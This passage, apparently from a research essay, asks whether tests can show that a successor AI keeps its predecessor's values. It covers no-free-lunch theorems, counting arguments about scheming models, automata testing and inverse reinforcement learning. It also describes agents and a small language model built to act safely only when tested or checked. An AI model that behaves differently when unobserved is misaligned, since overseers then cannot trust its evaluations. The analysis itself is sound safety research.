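The theorem also applies to an evaluator who compares two AI systems, because the evaluator is learning from examples too. Each example is a situation and what the successor did in it, and the evaluator has to predict what the successor will do in untested situations.

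### The eight situations under a uniform distribution

The successor in the earlier example can comply or refuse in each of eight situations, which gives 2^8 = 256 possible policies. Six test results rule out all but 2^2 = 4 of them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the theorem with the same numbers, using bowls of oatmeal that may or may not be tasty.

Suppose one evaluator predicts that the successor will keep agreeing with its predecessor in situations 7 and 8, while a perverse evaluator predicts that it will disagree in both. The predecessor complies in situation 7 and refuses in situation 8.

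| Successor in situation 7 | Successor in situation 8 | Mistakes by the evaluator who predicts agreement | Mistakes by the evaluator who predicts disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| complies | refuses | 0 | 2 |
| complies | complies | 1 | 1 |
| refuses | refuses | 1 | 1 |
| refuses | complies | 2 | 0 |

Over the four remaining policies, each evaluator makes eight predictions and gets four of them wrong.

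The uniform distribution gives each of the 256 policies a probability of 1/256. Of these, 64 agree with the predecessor in both situations 7 and 8, so before any test the chance that the successor agrees in both is 64/256, or 1/4. After six matches, four policies remain and one of them agrees in both, so the chance is still 1/4. It would also be 1/4 if the successor had acted differently from its predecessor in all six tests.

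The chance that the successor agrees in all eight situations rose from 1/256 to 1/4, entirely because of the six situations that the developers tested. In the larger example with 20 features, 48,576 situations remain untested after a million tests. Under the uniform distribution, the chance of agreement is 1/2 in any one of them and about one in 10^14,623 in all of them.

### An assumption that rules out learning

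Giving every policy the same probability is equivalent to tossing a fair coin for each situation to decide what the successor does there. Eight tosses produce any particular policy with probability (1/2)^8 = 1/256. The tosses are independent, so knowing the results of six doesn't help predict the other two. The starting assumption therefore already implies that testing teaches us nothing about untested cases. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite Rao and colleagues, who wrote in 1995 that the uniform distribution defines "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible".

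Equal probabilities commit a person to very definite beliefs, even though they may look like a modest way to express ignorance. Someone who holds them in the 20-feature example and sees a million matches in a row must be 95% sure that the successor agrees with its predecessor in 24,072 to 24,504 of the remaining 48,576 situations, which is about half.

Before the tests, the same person must also have thought that a million matches in a row had a probability of one in 2^1,000,000. Almost anyone who saw such a run would conclude that something other than coin tosses determines the successor's behavior.

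This explains how the theorem can be true alongside the 3/n bound, which holds for any policy as long as the tests are independent draws from one population. Under the uniform distribution, nearly every policy in the 20-feature example disagrees with the predecessor about half the time, so a tester would almost never see the 3,000 matches in a row needed to claim a disagreement rate below 0.1%. Sterkenburg and Grünwald resolve a similar puzzle about learning algorithms by showing that, under the uniform distribution and with a large enough sample, even the best rule on a learner's list has an error rate close to 1/2, so the learner has no good rule to find.

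Wolpert argued that nobody can formally justify preferring one algorithm to another without first justifying some non-uniform distribution. He did not claim that all algorithms do equally well in practice. He also defended the uniform distribution as the average case, because across all possible distributions any algorithm beats a given rival as often as it loses. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this only repeats the assumption one level up, by giving equal weight to distributions instead of labelings. They think it was Wolpert who needed to justify his assumption, and that he did not.

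### No method succeeds everywhere

A weaker result holds without any assumption about probabilities. Any rule that draws conclusions from data alone does badly in some possible world where another rule does well. For example, an evaluator who always predicts that matches will continue does badly if the successor complies in situation 8, and a more suspicious evaluator would have done better.

Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, proved results of this kind for learners who watch an endless sequence of zeros and ones and try to predict each next digit. Here, a method succeeds on a sequence if all its predictions are right from some point on. For every method, another succeeds on none of the same sequences, such as the one that always predicts the opposite digit. Belot also showed that every method succeeds on only countably many sequences (no more than there are whole numbers) and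 fails on uncountably many, a larger infinity.

But this does not make failure probable, because someone can consistently put all their probability on a countable set of sequences. The results show that every method has an inductive bias, meaning that it favors some possibilities over others, and that it works well only where that bias suits the world.

### Choosing a hypothesis class

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard learning methods were never meant to work from data alone. They call a method data-only if data are its only input, and model-dependent if the user must also supply a model, which sets out the possibilities the user takes seriously. For many methods, this model is a hypothesis class, such as all decision trees of a certain size.

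A common model-dependent method, empirical risk minimization, picks the rule in the class that made the fewest errors on the sample. Suppose the class contains N rules and the sample contains n independent draws from one population. On new draws from that population, the method's expected error rate exceeds the lowest rate in the class by at most

√(ln N / 2n).

With 3,000 examples, the excess is at most 3.4 percentage points for a thousand rules and 4.8 for a million. If the class contains all 2^1,048,576 policies in the 20-feature example, the formula gives about 1,100 percentage points, which sets no limit because the excess can't be more than 100.

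A perverse method that picks the rule with the most errors converges on the worst rule in the class. So once a user has chosen a class that contains both good and bad rules, the sensible method is provably better than the perverse one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that learning methods can be justified, but relative to a model, which here means the chosen class of rules. Someone with good reason to believe that the class contains a good rule also has good reason to trust the rule that the sensible method selects.

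In a comparison of two AI systems, the hypothesis class is the set of policies the evaluator considers possible for the successor. The conclusion the evaluator can draw from the six matches depends on this set. If it contains all 256 policies, four remain after the tests. If the evaluator has grounds to exclude every policy that depends on checking, the set contains only 16, and the six matches leave one, which agrees with the predecessor in every case.

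Suppose instead that the evaluator assumes only that the successor follows a simple checklist, refusing exactly when a fixed set of conditions all hold. Each of the three features may have to be present, may have to be absent, or may not matter, which makes 27 possible policies. Only two of them fit the six matches. One refuses every risky request from an unauthorized user, and the other refuses such requests only when somebody is checking. Both comply in situation 7, so that situation is settled, but they differ in situation 8, which remains open. The assumption rules out the odd policies but not the second of these two, which is the one the developers should worry about.

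The formula above does not help with situation 8, even when the class is small, because it bounds the error rate only on new cases drawn from the tested population.

The evaluator still has to defend the choice of class, and that defense will rely on earlier conclusions from experience, which need support in turn. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this. They think the theorems leave Hume's problem unchanged. Their position resembles Norton's view that local facts justify inductions, although they keep general rules of induction, which Norton rejects.

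They also point out that neural networks fit this picture poorly. A large network can represent almost any function, so its function class is too broad to express a useful assumption. Training seems to reach only a small part of that class, and which part depends on the training procedure as well as the network's design. A developer therefore has to find out what the successor's inductive bias is, and cannot simply state it as a statistician can state a model.

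### Real data are compressible

The uniform assumption also describes the data people work with poorly, as Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) showed in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*. They measured structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in some fixed language that outputs the data. A string of coin tosses hardly ever has a program much shorter than itself. The chance that it has one at least 20 bits shorter is at most about one in 500,000.

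The researchers trained neural networks to predict the labels in several real datasets, then used the networks to compress those labels. The better a network predicts, the fewer extra bits it takes to record the correct labels. The researchers also counted the bits needed to store the network and the code for unpacking it. For most of the datasets in table form, the total was still well below what random labels would require. The labels for two standard image collections were also compressible.

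Goldblum and colleagues then proved their own no-free-lunch theorem, in which models fail because the data can't be compressed. If labels are random, no model of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing on a large enough dataset. Real datasets are nothing like this, so Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the theorems should play no part in debates about how to build models.

That is a convincing reply to anyone who uses the theorems to dismiss machine learning in general, but it is less helpful to a developer worried about situation 8. Goldblum and colleagues themselves distinguish the existence of problems a learner handles badly from a model's failure on inputs that differ from its training data or that an adversary designed. Evidence that problems a learner handles badly are uncommon in practice doesn't show that a particular model will handle unfamiliar inputs well.

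Compressibility also does little to separate faithful successors from drifted ones. In the 20-feature example, a coin-toss policy takes about a million bits to write down. Given the predecessor, "do what the predecessor does" takes very few, and "do what the predecessor does, except when nobody is checking" takes only slightly more. The finding that real data have structure makes the coin-toss policy very implausible, but it doesn't count against either of the short ones. A preference for simplicity would favor plain agreement, but by how much depends on how strongly training prefers simple functions.

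### Counting goals instead of labelings

AI safety researchers have had much the same argument about what training produces. In a report on what he calls scheming, Joe Carlsmith considered a model that behaves well during training because it plans to pursue its own goals later. Such a model would match a trusted predecessor in any test it recognized as a test.

Carlsmith set out a counting argument for expecting scheming. A very wide range of goals could lead a model to scheme, and so to score well in training, while a model that scores well without scheming needs fairly specific goals. There are therefore "more" schemers than non-schemers among the models that score well, and other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

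Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied with a parody. Suppose a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. The number of functions that answer all 992 examples correctly has about 430 million digits, and nearly all of these functions fail on most other problems. If training produced the most numerous kind of function, we would expect the network to fail on new problems. In fact, networks trained on this task do well on them.

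Networks can learn bad functions, so inability doesn't explain why training usually finds good ones. As Belrose and Pope recount, Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to be nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on other data. Their weights were usually close to those of the good networks that ordinary training finds. So ordinary training somehow favors good networks, even though bad ones are nearby and more numerous.

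Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to all outcomes when there is no reason to favor any of them. The results depend on how someone divides up the outcomes. The principle gives each face of a die a 1/6 chance when applied to the six faces, but it implies that dice will often end up balanced on a corner when applied to the angles at which they could come to rest. Belrose and Pope reject the principle and put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

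The addition example is a reason to reject a count that gives every function equal weight, but it does not support such a low figure. The new problems were four-digit sums like the ones in training. Barman and colleagues found that networks could be nearly perfect on new sums of a familiar length but nearly always wrong on sums a few digits longer. Good results on new cases of a familiar kind are weak evidence about unfamiliar situations, where scheming would show.

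### Replies that weight the count

Carlsmith answered that the version he finds most persuasive is looser and doesn't assume all goals are equally probable. Suppose all you know is that Bob ate out on Saturday in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. It would be strange to feel sure that he didn't eat Chinese food. If you then learned that Bob loves Mexican food and hates Chinese, you should change your mind.

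On this view, the success of networks on new data is evidence of what training favors, just as Bob's past meals are evidence of what he likes. Critics still have to specify what training favors and show that this works against schemers. If training favors simplicity, that might even help schemers, because their goals can be very simple. But scheming also takes extra reasoning, and Carlsmith thought this counted against it more than the simple goals counted for it. He agreed that direct evidence about what training favors could easily outweigh any counting argument.

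Another AI safety researcher, Evan Hubinger, objected in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay that they had counted functions rather than settings of a network's weights. Many different settings can produce the same function, and simple functions have more settings than complicated ones. Suppose, for example, that all programs are 100 bits long. A function that needs 40 of those bits leaves 60 free, so 2^60 programs compute it, while only 2^50 programs compute a function that needs 50 bits. If we count programs instead of functions, the simpler function counts 1,024 times as much.

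With this correction, a count no longer predicts that networks will fail at new sums, because functions that generalize tend to be simpler than ones that store the examples and do something arbitrary elsewhere. Hubinger and others think a corrected count can still favor bad goals. A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* objects that giving more weight to shorter programs is no longer indifference, because it makes a substantive assumption about which programs are likelier.

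The rejoinder seems right, but it does not refute the corrected argument. It means that the argument's conclusion now depends mostly on the weights, and whether they resemble the biases of real training is an empirical question. Until someone settles that question, the number of bad goals is weak evidence.

A later commenter on the essay brought up a video game experiment that illustrates this. Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of going for the coin. When the researchers put the coin in random places in a couple of percent of training episodes, the problem went away. A vast number of bizarre policies also fit those episodes, but training produced none of them, so counting the policies that fit would have been a bad way to predict what the agent would learn. Yet when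 the coin was always on the right, training produced the wrong one of two simple policies, and tests with the coin in its usual place would not have exposed the error.

*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, still defends the argument, holding that if one type of outcome greatly outnumbers another, it is much more likely "absent any strong reason" to expect the other. With that condition, the argument is a default for people who know little about the process, and those who reject the principle of indifference would not accept even that. By contrast, Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, regards counting arguments for AI doom and the no-free-lunch theorems as the same mistake, because developers start from existing data and systems instead of drawing a mind at random. This starting point gives some reason to expect a successor to resemble its predecessor, but it does not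 show whether the resemblance extends to situation 8.

### Who has to justify what

An evaluator who is confident that the successor will refuse in situation 8 needs a reason to think it behaves the same whether or not it is being checked. More matches in situations 1 to 6 cannot provide that reason, so it has to come from other evidence, such as how the developers trained the successor or how it works internally.

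A skeptic who calls the matches worthless also has to justify that view. Situations 6 and 8 differ only in whether a person checks the action. Saying that a refusal in one carries no information about the other is a strong claim about how the successor works, and the no-free-lunch theorems assume it without evidence. The skeptic might be able to support a more limited claim, for example by showing that the successor can tell when somebody is checking and that its training rewarded refusals only then.

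## When is a finite set of tests enough?

A few tests can prove that two systems agree on every possible input if the evaluator already knows enough about the structure of both. In the eight-situation example, six matches became a proof once we assumed that a check doesn't change what the successor does. Statisticians use the term "identifiability" to mean that, given the stated assumptions, the available observations fit only one hypothesis. Some very simple systems show what kind of assumption is enough.

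### Points on a curve

Suppose two systems each take a number x and return the value of a polynomial, which is a sum of multiples of powers of x, such as 3x² − 2x + 5. The degree is the highest power, which is 2 in this example. If both polynomials have degree at most d and agree at d + 1 different values of x, they agree for every x.

To see why, subtract one polynomial from the other. The difference also has degree at most d, so it can equal zero at no more than d values of x unless it is zero everywhere. It equals zero at d + 1 values, so it is zero everywhere and the two polynomials are identical. For example, two straight lines that match at x = 1 and x = 2 must also match at x = 1,000,000, far from either test.

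Without a limit on the degree, no number of points is enough. Suppose the predecessor returns x, and the successor matches it at 1, 2 and 3. The successor may also be returning x, but it may instead be returning

x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3).

The added product is zero at all three tested values. At x = 4 it is 6, so the successor returns 10 where the predecessor returns 4. A test at x = 4 rules out this successor, but multiplying the product by (x − 4) gives another that passes all four tests, and repeating this step works after any finite number of tests.

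The tests still restrict which rival hypotheses about the successor remain possible. A polynomial that matches a straight line at 100 points is either that line or has a degree of at least 100. So each further match forces the remaining rivals to be more complicated. How reassuring this is depends on whether the evaluator has reason to think the successor isn't that complicated, and the matches can't provide that reason.

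The proof also requires exact answers. Suppose a tester knows that a system computes a straight line, but can measure its output at x = 0 and x = 1 only to within 0.01. The tester's prediction for x = 1,000 could then be wrong by almost 20. A language model's answers vary from one run to the next, so a tester can only estimate how likely each answer is. Even if the tester is right about the model's structure, small errors in those estimates could lead to large errors in predictions for inputs far from those tested.

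### Machines with a known number of states

Unlike a polynomial, an AI system may have memory, so its answer may depend on what happened earlier. The simplest systems with memory are finite-state machines, which are always in one of a finite number of internal states. The current state and the input together determine the machine's output and its next state, which may be the same as the current one. A vending machine that counts the coins it has received works like this.

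In 1956 Edward Moore proved that experiments alone can't identify a completely unknown finite-state machine. For any such machine and any finite experiment on it, other machines would produce the same results but differ in some further experiment. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) explains the proof. The tester's observations give a table of states and the moves between them, which could describe all of a small machine or part of a larger one. Observations can therefore establish a minimum number of states, but not a maximum.

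Suppose one machine always answers A, and another answers A to the first N inputs and B to every later one. The first needs one state, while the second has to count and so needs N + 1. A tester who has seen a million A's in a row has ruled out every counting machine with N below a million and none of the rest. This resembles the quus puzzle, with N in place of the number 57. *Building the Observer into the System* (2014) concludes more generally that a sealed machine's next output can be a complete surprise. An observer may suppose, on grounds of simplicity, that the machine has no behavior beyond what it has already shown, but this remains a hypothesis.

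Now suppose the tester learns from the blueprint that the machine has at most m states and a single button, so there is only one possible input. If the machine answers A to the first m presses, it will always answer A. Counting the starting state, it has then been in a state m + 1 times, but it has at most m different states, so it has been in one of them twice. From that point it repeats the same loop of states, and the tester has already seen every answer in the loop. With a limit of 1,000 states, if the first 1,000 answers are all A, every later answer will be A too.

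A machine with several buttons needs a more elaborate set of tests. The standard one is the W-method, which Vasilevskii published in 1973 and Chow in 1978. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) calls it a celebrated result, because a finite set of tests establishes equal outputs on infinitely many inputs. Suppose we know the predecessor's states and moves completely, while the successor is sealed but has at most k more states than the predecessor. Following the construction in *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024), each test has three parts:

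1. Apply a sequence of inputs that takes the predecessor from its starting state to one of its other states, or apply nothing to stay at the start. The tests include one such sequence for each state.
2. Apply up to k + 1 further inputs. The tests include every possible sequence of this length or shorter.
3. Apply a sequence that helps to identify the resulting state. The tester chooses a set of these in advance, so that any two of the predecessor's states respond differently to at least one of them.

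If the successor gives the same outputs as the predecessor in all these tests, the two machines give the same outputs for every sequence of inputs, however long. The identifying sequences show that the successor has at least as many distinct states as the predecessor, which leaves at most k others. The tester can reach any of these with at most k further inputs, and needs one more input to see what the successor does there.

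The number of tests needed for this guarantee grows very quickly with the number of extra states the successor may have. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) gives the number of tests as growing no faster than n² × p^(k + 1), where n is the number of states in the known machine, p is the number of possible inputs, and k is the number of extra states allowed. Each extra state multiplies the figure by p. For a machine with 10 states and 5 inputs, the formula gives 500 when k is 0, about 1.6 million when k is 5, and about 4.9 billion when k is 10.

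The growth occurs because each extra state lets a difference in behavior depend on a longer sequence of inputs. Take a predecessor that always answers A and needs only one state. A successor with k extra states could also answer A, except when someone enters a particular password of k + 1 inputs. The successor moves on one state for each correct input and goes back to the start after a wrong one. There are p^(k + 1) possible passwords, and the tester can't know which one the successor uses.

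### Why this fails for a language model

*New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) points out that there is usually no sensible basis for assuming that a sealed system has only a small number of states. Each additional yes/no variable in its memory can double the number, so ten variables can give 1,024 states and thirty can give more than a billion. The paper shows that two well-known ways of choosing tests cover a much larger class of machines than their inventors intended, which suggests that assumptions other than a small limit on the number of states can also be useful. Three other well-known methods do not always cover this larger class.

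A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. If we treat that text as the model's state, it has a finite number of states, one for each possible prompt. The W-method needs at least one test for each state of the predecessor, so the tester could never finish. Each extra state in the successor would multiply the amount of testing by the number of tokens in the vocabulary. A model that can save notes and read them later has even more memory. The method also assumes that the same state and input always produce the same output, but language models usually choose their words partly at random.

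Even for a tiny machine, a limit on the number of states would not help with a situation the tester did not anticipate. The W-method covers infinitely many sequences, but only sequences of inputs that the tester can produce. Suppose we treat the eight situations in our example as eight inputs to a machine with no memory. A complete set of tests would have to cover all eight, even the risky request that nobody checks, because we would not know how the machine responds to an omitted input just from knowing that it has only one state.

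A limit on a polynomial's degree is more useful because it ties the output at one value of x to the outputs at all the others. The corresponding fact about a successor AI would have to tie its behavior in one situation to its behavior in others. It is not clear what property of a network would correspond to a polynomial's degree when the behavior being tested is whether it refuses a request.

### Inferring values from choices

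A developer might hope to infer the successor's values from a limited set of tests, then use those values to predict its behavior in untested situations. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning study this kind of inference. They usually describe an agent's values with a reward function, which assigns a number to each possible state of the world. An agent behaves optimally if its actions maximize its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

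Many reward functions can fit the same behavior. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace this to three causes. One is that an agent with the same reward everywhere has no reason to prefer any action, so that reward function fits all behavior. Another, which is harmless, is that adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, changes no decision. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

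The remaining cause is that the environment may never have presented a choice that would reveal the difference. Amin and Singh imagine an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest route to a square marked x. It may care only about x, or it may also care a little about another square, y, and pass through it whenever a shortest route to x allows this. Both explanations fit everything the agent does in that maze. An experimenter can tell them apart by moving the walls. In one new maze, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, which shows that it values y and gives some idea of how much it values y compared with x.

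This ambiguity matters a great deal to a developer who wants to know what a successor will do when the walls move, but not to someone who only wants to imitate the agent in the original maze. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that most earlier work aimed at that kind of imitation, not at new tasks.

Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter with complete control over the environment can remove the ambiguity with few experiments. The experimenter first has the agent choose between pairs of states. Each round of choices halves the candidates for the best state, and a similar process finds the worst. The experimenter then offers the agent a choice between staying in another state and gambling between the best and worst states.

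Suppose the agent stays in its current state when a gamble offers a 60% chance of the best state, but takes the gamble when the chance is 80%. On a scale where the worst state is 0 and the best is 1, its current state must be worth between 0.6 and 0.8. Each further gamble halves that range. One environment can test many states at once, so the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error. For 1,000 states and an error of 0.01, about 27 environments are enough: ten to find the best state, ten to find the worst, and seven for the gambles.

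This is close to what a developer would want. If two agents' reward functions differ at most in scale, the same behavior is optimal for both in every environment made up of those states, including untested ones. A developer who could carry out the procedure on both predecessor and successor could rule out all but very small differences in what they value.

However, the result depends on strong assumptions. The agent must behave optimally, because otherwise an observer has to work out which choices express its values and which are mistakes. The experimenter must also see what the agent would do in every state and be able to change the effects of its actions at will. Amin and Singh consider this last assumption unrealistic. They point out that when an experimenter has only certain environments to choose from, even trying all of them may not be enough.

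They also simulated a more limited experimenter, who could only put up walls in a maze of 100 squares. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. With a single maze, the standard method's worst error on a square averaged more than 5, even for the best maze and settings they tried. They give a procedure for experimenters who can use several environments. It chooses each new environment to eliminate as many reward functions as possible, and they prove that it needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible procedure.

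Another assumption is that the agent has the same reward function in every environment, and someone worried about drift doubts something very close to this. Suppose a successor is cautious only when somebody is checking. One reward function can describe it only if the state includes whether somebody is checking. But then a risky request that nobody checks is a separate state with its own reward, and the experimenter has to offer the successor choices that involve that state.

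The experimenter also needs a complete list of states. The designers of OpenAI's hacking exercises did not plan for a message board where hundreds of other agents offered help. A reward function that covers only the planned states assigns no value to a state with that message board, so even a perfect estimate of the function would not have predicted what the agents did.

### What competent behavior reveals

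An agent's behavior depends on its beliefs as well as its values. If the successor complies in situation 8, it may not care about the danger, or it may not have noticed it. Amin and Singh avoid this problem by assuming that the agent behaves optimally, which requires it to know how its environment works. They then infer its values. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) instead assume that the agent's goal is known, and ask what they can infer from its choices about its knowledge of the world.

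Richens and Everitt consider an agent that observes part of its environment and makes a decision. An experimenter changes the environment, for example by fixing the value of some variable, and tells the agent what has changed. The agent's regret is how much worse it does than if it had made the best possible decision. Richens and Everitt prove that an agent with no regret under any such change must have learned a causal model of its environment, meaning which variables affect which others and with what probabilities. An observer could reconstruct that model from the agent's decisions alone. If the agent has a small amount of regret, the reconstruction is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the regret. The result covers almost all decision problems of the type they consider, except for very finely tuned cases.

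The proof works by finding the point where the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent bets at even odds on whether a lamp is lit. The lamp never lights with the switch off, and the experimenter turns the switch on with a probability the agent knows. If the agent begins to bet on "lit" when this probability passes 62.5%, it must think the switch works 80% of the time, because 62.5% of 80% is 50%. Enough such tests reveal the agent's whole model, including variables it never observes directly.

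Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. A doctor who keeps making good decisions there, without trial and error, must know a good deal about how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. Similarly, if a successor AI stays competent through many different changes to its environment, that is evidence that it has learned how the environment works and hasn't just memorized patterns in its training data.

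An accurate causal model is not evidence about the successor's values. The theorem assumes the agent's goal is known and does not cover changes to it. Richens and Everitt also prove that an agent with an accurate causal model can use it to pursue any goal in the same environment. A successor that kept the original values and one whose values changed could therefore have the same model and both do well. The model would help either one recognize that a request in situation 8 is dangerous, but whether it refused would depend on its values.

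The complete model follows only if the agent does well under every combination of changes that the theorem covers, and no finite set of tests includes them all. The proofs also leave out decisions that affect the environment, though Richens and Everitt expect that the proofs can be extended to cover them. Predicting a disease fits the current assumptions, but an assistant that edits files or runs programs does not, because it changes its environment as it works.

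### Systems that respond to signs of a test

A successor might behave well in tests because something about them differs from ordinary use, such as a standard set of instructions, an unusual format, or files that look artificial. It could respond to these features without recognizing them as signs of a test or intending to deceive anyone. If its behavior depends on a feature that is common in tests but less common elsewhere, its test results may be a poor guide to the rest of its behavior.

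Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models*, states a theorem about this with three assumptions:

1. The evaluator sees the system's behavior in only a finite set of interactions.
2. The systems that the evaluator considers possible include some whose behavior can depend on a signal that is correlated with testing.
3. Two of the possible systems behave identically in all the tested interactions but differently in some others.

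No test limited to those interactions can tell the two systems apart, however the results are judged. The systems behave identically in all of those interactions, so any set of results is as likely from one as from the other.

The theorem is correct, but it assumes most of its conclusion by assuming that two such systems exist. Moore proved that an undetected rival exists when nothing limits the number of states. Santos-Grueiro assumes one exists, arguing that large language models are flexible enough to make this plausible. He presents the result as conditional and accepts that identification could become possible again if the set of possible systems were severely restricted. The theorem makes explicit how a successor could pass the tests with changed values, but it does not show how likely this is.

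If two systems behave the same way in every tested interaction, those tests can't distinguish them, whether or not either system responds to signs that it is being tested. But if a system does respond to such signs, its behavior will tend to differ between tests and ordinary use, and more tests of the same recognizable kind would be unlikely to reveal the difference.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulation in which an agent has to cross a grid without stepping into lava. In the tests, visible guardrails always surround the bridge across the lava. In deployment, they are there only half the time. The first agent avoids lava regardless of the guardrails. The second also tries to take as few steps as possible, and uses a risky shortcut when it sees too few guardrails. Over 100,000 runs each, the first agent failed in 0.009% of the tests and the second in 0.008%. In deployment, the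 first failed in 0.024% of runs and the second in 48.4%.

Since Santos-Grueiro designed the second agent to behave this way, the simulation is not evidence about how often training produces such agents. He also describes an agent that has no preference for a shortcut but needs the guardrails to find its way. That agent would lack an ability rather than have different values, and good results with the guardrails in place can't distinguish the two cases. A tester who thought of removing the guardrails would quickly find that something was wrong in either case. Santos-Grueiro also deliberately trained a small language model to follow one policy when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they did not. This shows that such a model can exist, but not that ordinary training would produce one.

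### How much a system can learn about being in a test

A system can't treat tests and deployment differently if it sees nothing that distinguishes them. Santos-Grueiro turns this observation into a bound:

V ≤ √(2I).

Here V is the largest difference between the probability of any type of action in tests and its probability in deployment. I is the mutual information between what the system sees and whether it is being tested or deployed, which is roughly how much the first reveals about the second. I is zero if what the system sees reveals nothing about which situation it is in, and about 0.69 in the formula's units if tests and deployment are equally common and the system can always tell them apart.

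This limit holds because being in a test can affect the system's actions only through what it sees, so its actions can't contain more information about whether it is in a test than its observations do. If the clues would let an observer guess correctly 55% of the time, I is about 0.005, and the probability of an action can differ between tests and real use by at most about 10 percentage points. At 90%, the limit rises to about 86 points. With perfect clues, the formula gives 118 points, which sets no limit because probabilities can't differ by more than 100 points.

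This is very useful, for example, when the developers can make sure that the successor cannot detect whether somebody will check its action. Situations 6 and 8 then look identical to it, so I is zero and it must be equally likely to refuse in both. Refusals in situation 6 become direct evidence about situation 8. The developers don't have to infer from the successor's behavior that checking makes no difference, because they have made that true. But this requires that no clue gets through, which may be difficult to ensure with a capable system that can explore its surroundings.

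The bound is much less reassuring when a new situation is visibly unlike any test. The system can then recognize the difference from the situation itself, which developers can't hide because the system has to respond to it. For example, an agent that finds hundreds of other agents on a message board can easily distinguish this from an exercise it was meant to do alone. In such a situation, I is at or near its maximum, and the bound allows any behavior.

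Averaging over all of deployment gives a smaller bound but doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 1% of deployment is visibly unlike any test and the other 99% looks exactly like the tests. Then I is only about 0.0035, and the bound allows a difference of about 8 percentage points. The successor could abandon its predecessor's caution in every unfamiliar case and still stay well within that bound.

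## Does a shared training process show that the successor kept the same values?

Developers know more about a successor than its test results, because they trained it. They often train it with data and methods similar to those used for its predecessor, and sometimes from the same starting point. Since similar causes usually have similar effects, a developer may argue that two systems that were trained alike, and that behave alike on thousands of tests, probably also behave alike in situations nobody tested.

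Unlike further matches, this argument can provide evidence about situations in which the successor hasn't been tested. Suppose the predecessor has been in use for two years and many customers have switched off the checking step. It has encountered situation 8, the risky and unauthorized request that nobody checks, ten thousand times, and has nearly always refused. The successor's tests leave situation 8 out. If whatever made the predecessor refuse there also went into the successor, the predecessor's record is evidence of how the successor would act in situation 8. The shared training would be the kind of local fact that Norton thinks every induction needs.

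This argument works only if the shared part of the training determines behavior in situation 8. If chance or something new in the successor's training determines it, the predecessor's record is little evidence of how the successor would behave. In situations that neither system has met, the argument can show only that the two would act alike, not that either would act well.

### What two systems can share

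Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the text in a huge collection. In fine-tuning, developers train it further, either on examples of good answers or by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. Both stages involve randomness, most of which developers control with a random seed, a number that determines things like the network's initial weights and the order of the training examples.

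A "shared training process" can therefore mean several things:

- The same recipe: developers repeat both stages with the same data and settings but a new seed.
- The same starting weights: both networks begin pretraining from the same random numbers.
- The same pretrained model: developers pretrain once and fine-tune the result twice.
- The predecessor's outputs: developers train the successor on text that the predecessor wrote.

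Two systems fine-tuned from one pretrained model have a great deal in common, so one would expect them to generalize alike.

### A hundred fine-tunings of one model

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained copy of BERT, an early language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and in the initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

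On new examples like those in their training data, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. The researchers then used a diagnostic set meant to expose shortcuts, such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. A model that relies on this shortcut will conclude from "the doctor visited the lawyer" that the lawyer visited the doctor. On examples that swapped subject and object, the best model got 66.2% right and the worst got none.

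The models' results were reasonably consistent in five of the diagnostic set's six main categories. In the sixth, where the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. A researcher who checked only one category, chosen at random, would have had a five in six chance of missing this variation.

McCoy and colleagues think that when a network's inductive biases are weak, training is about equally likely to lead it to any of many solutions. Machine learning researchers call this problem underspecification, and D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) discuss it in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many systems that do equally well on the standard test but behave differently elsewhere. So the training data and test results don't determine which rule a network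 learned.

Some differences between runs are only measurement noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on another language task. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs. The estimated standard deviation on an unlimited supply of similar examples was only 0.21 points, so about 93% of the variance came from the particular test set. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so only about 14% of the variance came from the test set. Noise this small can't explain a range from 0% to 66.2%, but a successor could score one point below its predecessor without having learned anything different.

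### Refusals in repeated training runs

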